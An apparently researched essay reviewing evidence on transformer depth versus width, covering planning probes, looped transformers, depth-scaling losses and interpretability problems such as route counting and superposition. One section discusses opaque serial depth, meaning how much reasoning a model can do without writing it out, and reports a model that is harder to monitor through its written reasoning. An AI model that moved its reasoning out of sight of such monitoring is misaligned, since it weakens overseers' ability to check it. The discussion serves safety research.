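The researchers looked for the plan with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read specific information from a network's internal vectors. They froze the trained network, added the name of a quantity to the end of a problem, and trained the probe to predict whether the solution needs that quantity. They also allowed a small adjustment to the embeddings so that the network could handle the new format. The probes were highly accurate before the network had written anything, and much more accurate than the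 same probes on an untrained network.

Probing each layer of a 20-layer network separately showed where this information appears. In the classroom problem, the desks are one step away from the question and the tables are two. Probes of early layers identified necessary quantities close to the question, while probes of later layers were more accurate for quantities up to eight steps away. This suggests that the network works backwards from the question, layer by layer.

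A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network uses it. The network's mistakes are stronger evidence. In one test with altered questions, its correct solutions included 1,280 unnecessary quantities. The probe had wrongly classed about 80% of these as necessary, although it classified roughly 90% of all quantities correctly. The network therefore tended to compute the quantities marked as necessary in its internal plan.

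This explanation has two limits. If the training solutions also wrote out the backward planning, the network would need less depth. And an eight-step plan doesn't necessarily require eight layers, since one layer might handle several steps with some loss of accuracy. For a simple chain of lookups, the doubling method in Sanford and colleagues' theorems covers eight steps in about three rounds. The shallow networks may therefore have failed partly because training didn't find an efficient method, rather than because four layers can't represent one.

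### Simpler tasks and matched language models

Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, found that on a set of simple sequence tasks, a transformer with one attention layer could memorise well but fell short on reasoning and generalisation. Those tasks needed at least two attention layers, and one that required generalising from context could need three. Their explanation is that one attention layer can carry out only certain simple operations, and the harder tasks combine several of these.

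Of the results on transformers, this one matches the original hypothesis most closely, but the thresholds are specific to those tasks, since a single layer is enough for modular addition. The result also provides little evidence about large language models, all of which have far more than three layers.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) compared three families of larger networks in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. Compositional generalisation means combining familiar parts in new ways, such as understanding "the cat saw the otter" after meeting otters only as the subject of a sentence. All the networks in a family had the same total number of parameters (41, 134 or 374 million). Deeper networks had narrower MLPs but token vectors of the same width.

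After pretraining on ordinary text and further training on the test tasks, the deeper networks generalised better. The gains shrank quickly as layers were added, so the researchers recommend making transformers shallower than usual when speed matters. Deeper networks were also better at predicting ordinary text, but this didn't fully account for their advantage on new combinations. The experiment supports the idea that depth helps at a fixed size, though most of the benefit comes well before a network becomes "skinny" in gwern's sense.

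### Adding depth without adding parameters

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so it gains depth without gaining parameters or becoming narrower. This makes it the cleanest way to separate the effect of depth from those of size and width. A few ordinary layers usually come before and after the loop. With *P* layers before the loop, *K* inside it, *C* after it and *R* passes through it, the network stores *P* + *K* + *C* layers and runs *P* + *RK* + *C*.

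*Loopback Transformer* (Ouyang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to compare looped and ordinary networks. Its smallest looped network has two layers, then four layers that run four times, then two more, so it stores 8 layers and runs 20. The researchers trained this network and ordinary networks of 8 and 20 layers, all with a width of 768, on 3.8 billion tokens of text. The last column gives the loss on text not used in training. Loopback is the researchers' improved version of the loop.

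| Network | Layers stored | Layers run | Parameters outside embeddings and output layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 8 | 56.6 million | 2.738 |
| Plain loop | 8 | 20 | 56.6 million | 2.680 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 20 | 141.6 million | 2.623 |
| Loopback | 8 | 20 | 56.7 million | 2.619 |

Loss here is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct next token. Reusing the layers lowered the loss by 0.057, which means the geometric mean of *p* rose by about 6%. Storing 20 separate layers instead of 8 lowered the loss by another 0.057. So about half the benefit of going from 8 ordinary layers to 20 came from running more layers, and half came from having more parameters. Reusing the layers took two and a half times as much layer computation per token as running them once.

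Loopback changes how the passes combine. An ordinary residual connection adds every layer's output at full strength, so if successive passes produce similar outputs, their common part accumulates. Loopback multiplies the loop's contributions by a quarter at the end of every pass, so after four passes the first pass's contributions have a weight of 1/256. A small attention mechanism then redistributes the total weight, while the input to the loop stays at full strength. The shrinking alone reduced the loss to 2.622, level with the ordinary 20-layer network.

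Loopback roughly matched the ordinary network, doing slightly better in two of three seeds and slightly worse in the third. At 374 million parameters, it was ahead by 0.023 and 0.026 in two seeds, with 58% as many parameters as the ordinary network outside the embeddings and output layer.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) found that *k* layers looped *L* times nearly matched *kL* separate layers on addition, chains of lookups and synthetic mathematics. In language models, looping hurt memorisation and general text prediction compared with using separate layers throughout, but looped models stayed competitive on reasoning tasks and sometimes did better. This makes sense if the capacity for facts depends on the number of parameters while reasoning depends more on the number of steps. These results are probably the best experimental support for the first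 claim in the LessWrong thread, although reusing layers is a different design from stacking many narrow ones.

A network that had learned one step of a general procedure in its loop should still work when the loop runs for more passes than in training. In ordinary language models this mostly fails. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the number of passes in their smallest networks from four to eight without retraining, loss rose by 0.454 in the plain loop and by 0.060 in Loopback, an effect researchers call overthinking. In a Loopback model at the 3-billion-parameter scale, one extra pass raised average accuracy on thirteen tests from 49.45% to 50.17%, but each average has a standard error of around 0.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. At least with ordinary training on text, what the loop learns is tuned to a particular number of passes.

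### Small language models

Unlike the controlled tasks, ordinary text has no known rule to check for, so studies compare prediction loss or scores on standard tests. The common belief, which goes back to early scaling work by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, is that performance depends on the total number of parameters and hardly at all on shape.

*MobileLLM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) challenged this for models small enough to run on a phone. It compared nine networks of about 125 million parameters and ten of about 350 million, varying depth and width within each group and training each network on 250 billion tokens. Deeper and thinner networks generally scored higher on tests of common sense, question answering and reading comprehension. At around 125 million parameters, networks with 30 or even 42 layers clearly outperformed those with 12, the usual number at that size.

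Matching networks by total parameters favours depth here, because narrower networks have fewer embedding parameters. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and separate tables for input and output, a network of width 512 uses 33 million parameters for embeddings, and one of width 768 uses 49 million. Out of 125 million, that leaves 92 million for the layers of the narrower network and 76 million for those of the wider one. The deeper networks' advantage may come partly from having about a fifth more parameters in their layers. Matching total parameters is still the right comparison for a phone, since the embeddings take up memory too.

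The tests also don't isolate reasoning. The advantage of depth was especially clear on reading comprehension and on TriviaQA, which consists mostly of factual questions. If depth helped only with multi-step reasoning, it would probably make little difference on TriviaQA. Deeper networks may simply have been better language models at this size.

Liu and colleagues also tried running layers twice. At 125 million parameters, the average score on eight common-sense tests rose from 44.6% to between 44.8% and 45.2%, depending on the order of the repeated layers. At 350 million, it rose from 49.6% to between 50.1% and 50.7%. The gains are small, but every order raised the score at both sizes, and the gains can't come from extra parameters or a different split of parameters between layers and embeddings.

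### When more layers raise the loss

Ouyang and colleagues got the opposite result for very deep networks. They trained ordinary transformers with 16 to 64 layers. They kept the amount of training text fixed and the total number of parameters within 5% of a 24-layer reference. At 374 million parameters, the width fell from 1,216 at 16 layers to 640 at 64. The best network had 24 layers and a width of 1,024. The 64-layer network's loss was 0.076 higher, which more than cancels the gain that looping produced in the smaller networks. At 778 million parameters, the best depth was again 24 layers, and the loss at 64 layers was 0.035 higher.

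A shortage of parameters in the layers can't explain the penalty, because the deeper networks use fewer parameters for embeddings and have more in their layers (340 million at 48 layers, compared with 308 million at 24). The researchers also tested other learning rates. At the smaller size, both lower and higher rates gave worse results at 48 and 64 layers in shorter runs. At the larger size, a higher rate changed the loss by less than 0.01 at every depth they tested, up to 48 layers.

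However, Loopback's results suggest that the penalty for depth and narrowness is avoidable. At 374 million parameters, Loopback's advantage over the ordinary transformer grew from 0.003 at 16 layers to 0.073 at 64. Its loss rose by only about 0.026 between 24 and 64 layers, a third of the ordinary transformer's rise. At 778 million parameters, Loopback's best depth was 48 layers. Both designs had the same widths and Loopback stored fewer parameters, so much of the ordinary transformer's penalty probably comes from how its layers add up their results.

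This also fits the difference in the size of the penalty. Halving the width of a narrow network may do more harm than halving that of a wide one, so larger models could trade more of their width for extra layers. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### A claim that most models are too deep

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) make a much stronger case for width. They trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters and argue that today's largest models have several times too many layers. The table compares their results for networks with similar numbers of parameters at the three largest sizes.

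| Size | Shallowest network | Best network | Deepest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 billion | 12 layers, loss 2.847 | 24 layers, loss 2.821 | 80 layers, loss 2.978 |
| About 3 billion | 16 layers, loss 2.553 | 40 layers, loss 2.519 | 72 layers, loss 2.681 |
| About 7 billion | Not tested | 32 layers, loss 2.298 | 64 layers, loss 2.417 |

The strongest claim is about the 7-billion-parameter result, which compares only two networks. The wide one had 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 6.86 billion parameters. The deep one had 64 layers, a width of 2,816 and 6.38 billion parameters, so it was 7% smaller and used about 10% less computation. Those differences are probably too small to explain a gap of 0.119. But two networks aren't enough to find the best depth, which could be 24 or 45 layers.

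The paper is a preprint by two statistics researchers at the University of Rajshahi in Bangladesh, who promise to release the code only after a journal or conference accepts the paper. They trained every network with one seed and the same peak learning rate, regardless of shape. They use training loss as a stand-in for loss on unseen text, which is reasonable because no text repeats, but their error bars show only how much the loss varied near the end of each run, not how much it would vary between seeds.

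Some of the paper's parameter counts are inconsistent. One passage gives the two largest networks 6.92 and 7.08 billion parameters, which would make the deep one larger, but the layer counts and widths support the lower figures. The paper also lists 3.03 billion parameters for a 56-layer network of width 2,176, while its formula gives 3.40 billion.

Fahim and Karim advise never using more than about 2.5 ln *W* layers, but their own best networks at the three largest sizes exceed that limit. The rule allows 19, 19 and 21 layers, and the networks have 24, 40 and 32. The claim that GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 3 are 3.6 to 4.9 times too deep relies on nearly the same formula, so there is little reason to believe it.

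Their derivation of how depth and width should grow with computation also fails. In the range they consider, the loss depends on depth *D* and width *W* only through the product *DW*², which sets the number of parameters. Minimising the loss can therefore determine how large a network should be, but not how to divide that size between depth and width.

The raw results still show a plausible pattern. Both this study and the one by Ouyang and colleagues find that intermediate depths work best and that very deep, narrow networks perform clearly worse. Performance also varies fairly little across the middle range. At about 1 billion parameters, networks with 12, 24 and 48 layers differ by less than 0.03, although the 12-layer network is twice as wide as the 48-layer one.

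### Training trouble and hidden gains

Another result from Fahim and Karim shows how training difficulty can hide a benefit of depth. At a fixed width of 512, loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. The 24-layer network could in principle match the 16-layer one exactly, by setting the output of its eight extra layers to zero so that the residual connections pass the signal through unchanged. It did worse either because training found a worse solution or because of chance differences between single runs. Overfitting isn't the cause, since training used each piece of text only once. Loss partly recovered at 32 layers, which makes chance more likely.

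The paper blames weak gradients in the early layers. The researchers measured gradients after 1,000 steps and found that they shrank exponentially on the way back through the network, more slowly in wider ones:

$$\frac{\text{gradient at layer }\ell}{\text{gradient at layer }D}\approx e^{-(D-\ell)/\tau},\qquad \tau\approx 2.06\,W^{0.44}.$$

For the 80-layer network of width 1,024, τ is about 43, so the first layer would receive about 16% of the gradient that reaches the last. All the networks were trained with AdamW, which rescales its steps and so largely cancels a uniform shrinkage of the gradient, so the first layer need not learn only 16% as fast. Noisier gradients, or layers whose contributions get lost in the running total, could still hinder learning. Loopback's success at 64 layers favours the second of these explanations.

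Average loss can also hide an improvement in reasoning because very few tokens in ordinary text depend on several steps of inference. Suppose these make up 1% of tokens, and a deeper network raises the probability of the correct one from 50% to 90%. This lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.59 but the average by only 0.006. If the deeper network's narrow layers raise the loss on all the other tokens by 0.01, its average loss will be higher even though it reasons better. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that early scaling studies may have missed the effect of depth partly because training text contains little mathematics.

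Some evidence suggests that gains can be uneven in this way. At the 3-billion-parameter scale, Loopback's loss was 0.016 lower than the ordinary transformer's on general text, but 0.057 lower on worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on six sets of word problems was 6.4%, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary transformer. Both networks ran 24 layers, so the comparison tests layer reuse rather than depth. With one run each and such low accuracy, it proves little about reasoning, but it does show that a small difference in average loss can go with a larger one on mathematical text.

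Average test scores can exaggerate the difference between two architectures. In a 32-layer comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, a plain looped transformer and an ordinary transformer had almost the same loss (2.437 and 2.440), but the looped one scored 1.7 points higher on average across thirteen tests. Nearly two-thirds of that difference came from one set of yes-or-no questions, on which the ordinary transformer did worse than guessing. So neither loss nor a single average score can replace tests in which researchers control the number of reasoning steps.

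### What developers build

Large language models are deep but also very wide. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, PaLM has 118 layers and a width of 18,432, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. These models have about 100 to 160 units of width per layer, compared with 29 in the 20-layer network that did well on school mathematics. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model has only 32 layers.

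The depths and widths that developers choose are weak evidence about which network reasons or generalises best, because speed and past training success also influence the choice. Layers have to run one after another, so a deep network takes longer to produce each token, while the work within a wide layer is easier to divide among chips. Developers also tend to start from depths and widths that have trained reliably before.

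## The interpretability cost of deep, narrow networks

Chan complains that stacked MLP layers soon become uninterpretable. Depth and narrowness are two possible causes. Depth multiplies the routes that information can take through a network, and narrowness forces each layer to represent more things with fewer units. A deep, narrow network would have both problems, and a tool that solves one may not help with the other.

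### Counting routes

Residual connections let information pass through a block of layers or around it. Two blocks give four routes from input to output: around both, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Each further block doubles the number, so *L* blocks give 2^*L* routes. A transformer layer contains two such blocks, attention and an MLP, so a 12-layer transformer has 2²⁴ routes, or nearly 17 million.

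Most of these routes may not matter much. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 54-block (110-layer) ResNet on CIFAR-10 and then deleted blocks. Deleting one block removes half the routes, but test error barely changed unless the block reduced the image's resolution. In a plain 15-layer network, which has only one route, deleting any layer cut accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks left the ResNet with about a thousandth of its routes (Veit et al. say a millionth), but its error was still only around 20%.

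Veit and colleagues also found that the gradient along a single route shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the route. The typical route passes through about 55 layers, but most of the gradient came from routes of 10 to 34 layers.

Deep networks would be much easier to explain if only short routes mattered, because few routes are short. In a 12-block network, just 79 of the 4,096 routes pass through two blocks or fewer. However, the results on short routes come from photographs, and a network that follows a rule with many dependent steps has to use long routes. Ignoring long routes is therefore riskiest in the networks that benefit most from depth.

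### When the routes add up

In transformers without MLPs, researchers can calculate the effect of each route separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did this by holding the attention patterns fixed, so that each token draws on the same other tokens throughout. Every layer is then linear. If *A* and *B* are the operations of two attention layers, the whole network computes

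$$(1+B)(1+A)=1+A+B+BA,$$

with one term for each route. With 12 heads (parallel lookups) per layer, two layers give 1 direct route, 24 routes through a single head and 144 through a pair. In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the pairs had little effect, so they could concentrate on the other 25.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out how the network computes them. Each head does this by comparing a query vector from one token with a key vector from another. In the second layer, each vector can draw on the original token or on any of the 12 first-layer heads, so every head's comparison has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Even at this scale, a software bug hid some of the connections, and the corrected diagram showed that two important heads also relied on a first-layer head missing from the original diagram.

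MLPs prevent an exact expansion because their units are nonlinear. Suppose one route contributes 3 to a ReLU unit's input and another contributes −2. The unit outputs 1, but applying it to each route separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Each route's effect therefore depends on the other. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes Jet Expansions, a framework that also splits a residual network into a sum of paths, but with nonlinear layers such a sum has to rely on approximations. This is a serious gap, since MLPs hold two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer's layers.

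### Why the best-understood networks have one layer

A one-layer transformer has only one MLP. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, they can use linear steps to trace the MLP's inputs back to the tokens and its outputs forward to the answer scores.

Nanda and colleagues relied on this in their work on modular addition. The matrix that turns MLP units into answer scores had about ten important directions, two for each of five frequencies. They then replaced parts of the network with the exact trigonometric formulas, which consistently did not harm performance and sometimes improved it. In a network with three MLPs, the middle one has nonlinear layers on both sides, so researchers cannot read off its inputs or outputs in this way.

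Deeper examples are also scarce partly by choice, since one layer is enough for modular addition and researchers who want to understand grokking have little reason to add more. Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results for networks with other numbers of layers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) analysed MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the MLPs, the researchers could replace the input to every unit in every layer with a sum of simple waves, some depending on *a* and the others on *b*, and keep 100% test accuracy. In transformers this worked well only for the first layer. Units in later layers often mixed these waves with others that depend on *a* + *b*, which required a more complicated formula. This is good evidence that a few extra layers don't make a network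 uninterpretable, but the formulas describe what each unit responds to without fully explaining how the layers below produce that response.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a task that needs more steps. They trained a six-layer transformer of width 128 on random trees with 16 points. Given a shuffled list of links, the network had to write the path from the root to a chosen end point. It got 99.7% of unseen trees right.

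The first layer links each point to its parent. Later layers start at the goal and climb the tree one level each, so the network can climb up to five levels before it writes the next point.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced each attention head's output with the same head's output on a different tree that had the same point at the relevant level. If the explanation is right, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five links, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

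On longer paths, the explanation still fitted the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two led to confident mistakes. The network also used other methods. It built partial paths at token positions it didn't need for anything else and joined them later, and the last two layers favoured branches that didn't end immediately. The analysis covers only lists ordered from the ends of the tree up to the root, and nearly all the mechanisms it describes are in attention heads. It therefore doesn't show that researchers can interpret a stack of six MLPs.

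### Five features in two dimensions

Narrowness causes a different problem, called superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A layer with two dimensions can represent only two features along perpendicular directions, but it can represent more if their directions overlap.

Suppose a layer represents five features as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the layer's vector points in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only the first feature.

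The method fails if the first and third features are present together. Their readings fall to 0.19, while the reading for the second feature, which lies between them, rises to 0.62. After the same subtraction, only the second feature's reading remains, although that feature is absent. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

Superposition also makes single units hard to interpret. A unit that records the horizontal position in this example gives 1 for the first feature and 0.31 for the second and fifth. If these three features were French text, dates and cooking instructions, the unit would respond to all of them, and a value of 0.31 could mean that a date is present or that the text is slightly French. Elhage and colleagues found MLP units in language models hard to explain and suspected that superposition was the reason. The exceptions were some units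 about 5% of the way through the network, which often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

A deeper transformer also has more layers communicating through the same vector for each token. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding MLPs together have 100 times as many units as the vector has dimensions. The table gives this ratio for whole networks with 85 million non-embedding parameters, and shows how crowded the vector would be if each network had to represent 10,000 features.

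| Layers | Width | MLP units per dimension | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,536 | 12 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 768 | 48 | 13 |
| 48 | 384 | 192 | 26 |

The third column depends only on depth, because widening a standard transformer adds units and dimensions in the same proportion. The last column depends only on width. A deep, narrow network is therefore more crowded by both measures, but it might need fewer features if it has learned a simpler rule.

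No published study appears to compare the interpretability of networks that have different shapes but the same number of parameters. The closest evidence comes from McCracken and colleagues, who varied the width of one-layer networks. In narrower networks, more units responded to a second frequency as well as their main one, while units in wider networks were each close to a single wave. Superposition would predict this, but the wider networks also had more parameters.

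A matched comparison on modular addition would take little compute. A one-layer transformer of width 128 and a four-layer one of width 64 both have about 197,000 parameters outside their embeddings. Researchers could replace parts of each with the same trigonometric formulas and measure how much accuracy remains.

### Training examples as features

Superposition can also store memorised examples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied a toy network that squeezes 10,000 features into two dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

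$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b).$$

Here *x* is the input, *W* is a matrix of weights and *b* is a list of constants. Each feature was zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical input had about ten active features. The researchers varied only the number of training examples and trained each network for 50,000 steps on its whole dataset.

With few examples, the directions of the features looked random. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the vectors for the training examples, they found a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was treating each example as a feature. With thousands of examples, the network instead arranged five of the real features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate numbers of examples, neither plot showed a clear pattern, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell.

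The independent researcher Adam Jermyn replicated the main pattern, though his networks began learning real features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. This change came when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data, and changing the weight decay didn't shift that point. In another test, one example repeated five times among 30,000 took the place of one of the five features, so a network can store general features and a memorised example side by side.

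These results suggest that a layer can look uninterpretable because researchers are searching for general features in a network that has stored examples. However, the experiment used only one small network design, without stacked layers. It shows how the amount of data affects what a narrow layer stores, but not whether deep networks store fewer examples than shallow ones.

### Tools for untangling layers

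Sparse feature dictionaries are a tool for analysing superposition. They approximate a layer's vector as the sum of a few directions from a much longer list, which a separate training process finds. For the pentagon, the list would have five entries, and most inputs would need only one. The approximation leaves some of the vector unexplained, and a dictionary for one layer does not show how the next layer uses its features.

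Cross-layer replacement models, in use since 2025, also address depth. They replace the MLPs with sparse features that read from one layer and can write to several later ones. A feature that several layers pass along can then count as one step instead of many. Researchers can draw an attribution graph for a chosen input, showing how strongly each feature influences other features and the answer. With the attention patterns fixed, these influences are additive, much like the routes in a transformer without MLPs. But each graph covers only one input and doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular positions.

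Errors from replacing layers are a particular concern in deep networks because they could compound. If they did, and each replacement kept 95% of the relevant information, 86% would be left after 3 layers, 54% after 12 and 9% after 48. These figures are invented, and residual connections should reduce the losses by carrying earlier results past the replaced layers. Still, replacements that work well one at a time could fail when researchers replace every layer at once.

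Weight-sparse transformers are trained with most of their weights set to zero. Each unit has only a few connections, which leaves far fewer paths to trace. This approach requires training a new network instead of explaining an existing one. It may suit wide networks better than narrow ones, because extra width gives features more room while sparsity limits the number of connections. Golubeva and colleagues' results on sparse image networks suggest that wide, sparse networks can be accurate, although they removed connections at random and didn't study interpretability.

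### Reasoning that never appears as text

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which lets people check the models' reasoning without examining their internals. Depth can weaken this check by letting a model do more steps internally.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations between one readable step and the next. Each operation can combine only two numbers, so a long sum is computed by adding numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, until one number remains. Doubling a layer's width therefore adds only one round to each sum, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the length of the chain.

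Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and *S* tokens of text:

$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17).$$

For 1,024 tokens, the three networks in the table above could do at most 213, 804 and 3,024 steps in a row without writing anything. The limit for the 48-layer network is about 14 times that for the 3-layer one, with the same number of parameters. For comparison, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits of 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion.

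These figures are upper limits on what a network could do, and a trained network may use much shorter chains. They also depend heavily on which steps count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a model that repeatedly revises a block of text before finishing it. Its upper limit was 23,571 if people can read the intermediate versions and 608,016 if they can't, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model.

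Written reasoning can also become less useful for reasons other than added layers. Sheffield and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's chief scientist said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think extra depth could have contributed, but they say the cause is unclear.

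### Is a compact algorithm easier to explain?

The main counter-argument is that a deep network might be easier to explain, despite spreading its computation over more layers, if depth leads it to learn a short rule instead of a long table of cases. *A Toy Model of Universality* supports part of this argument by describing the memorised solution to modular addition as more complex than the general one.

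Elhage and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer without MLPs works much like a set of lookup tables. Each entry shows how an earlier word and the current word together change the chance of the next one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one of a head's expanded matrices has 2.5 billion entries. The researchers understood how the tables worked but couldn't hold their contents in mind. The tables also led to predictable mistakes. A head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

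Two-layer models learned something closer to an algorithm. An attention head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. A second-layer head then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Potter", for example, the model predicts "Potter" when "Mrs" appears again. The same procedure worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a table of common phrases could not predict.

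This supports the counter-argument, because researchers can describe the second layer's most important behaviour in two sentences. The extra layer added an algorithm, but many heads in the two-layer model still seemed to work as tables, which researchers would also have to explain.

Modular addition gives a similar result. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs that receive each number through its own input unit. With one hidden layer, these networks learned every possible frequency, which would be 48 for addition modulo 97. With a second hidden layer, they learned far fewer, and the number grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. A theorem in the paper shows why so few are enough. Six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer modulo 97 scores at least 10% below the right one. For addition modulo 970, seven frequencies are enough to do the same.

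An explanation with six frequencies is shorter than one with 48, so depth made the algorithm more compact here. However, adding a trainable embedding table to the one-layer network had the same effect, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why either change works. Both kinds of network had learned the rule, so this example doesn't compare a rule with a memorised table.

The tree-climbing transformer is probably the best example of a compact algorithm spread over many layers. A single instruction, to move up one level of the tree, describes several of its layers. It also uses other methods for long paths, which make the full explanation longer, but still far shorter than a list of the 150,000 training trees.

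A short algorithm can still be hard to find. In each of these cases, researchers had chosen a simple task or had a good idea what to look for. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* notes that exact analysis is difficult even for some other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not all have a known formula to compare with the network.
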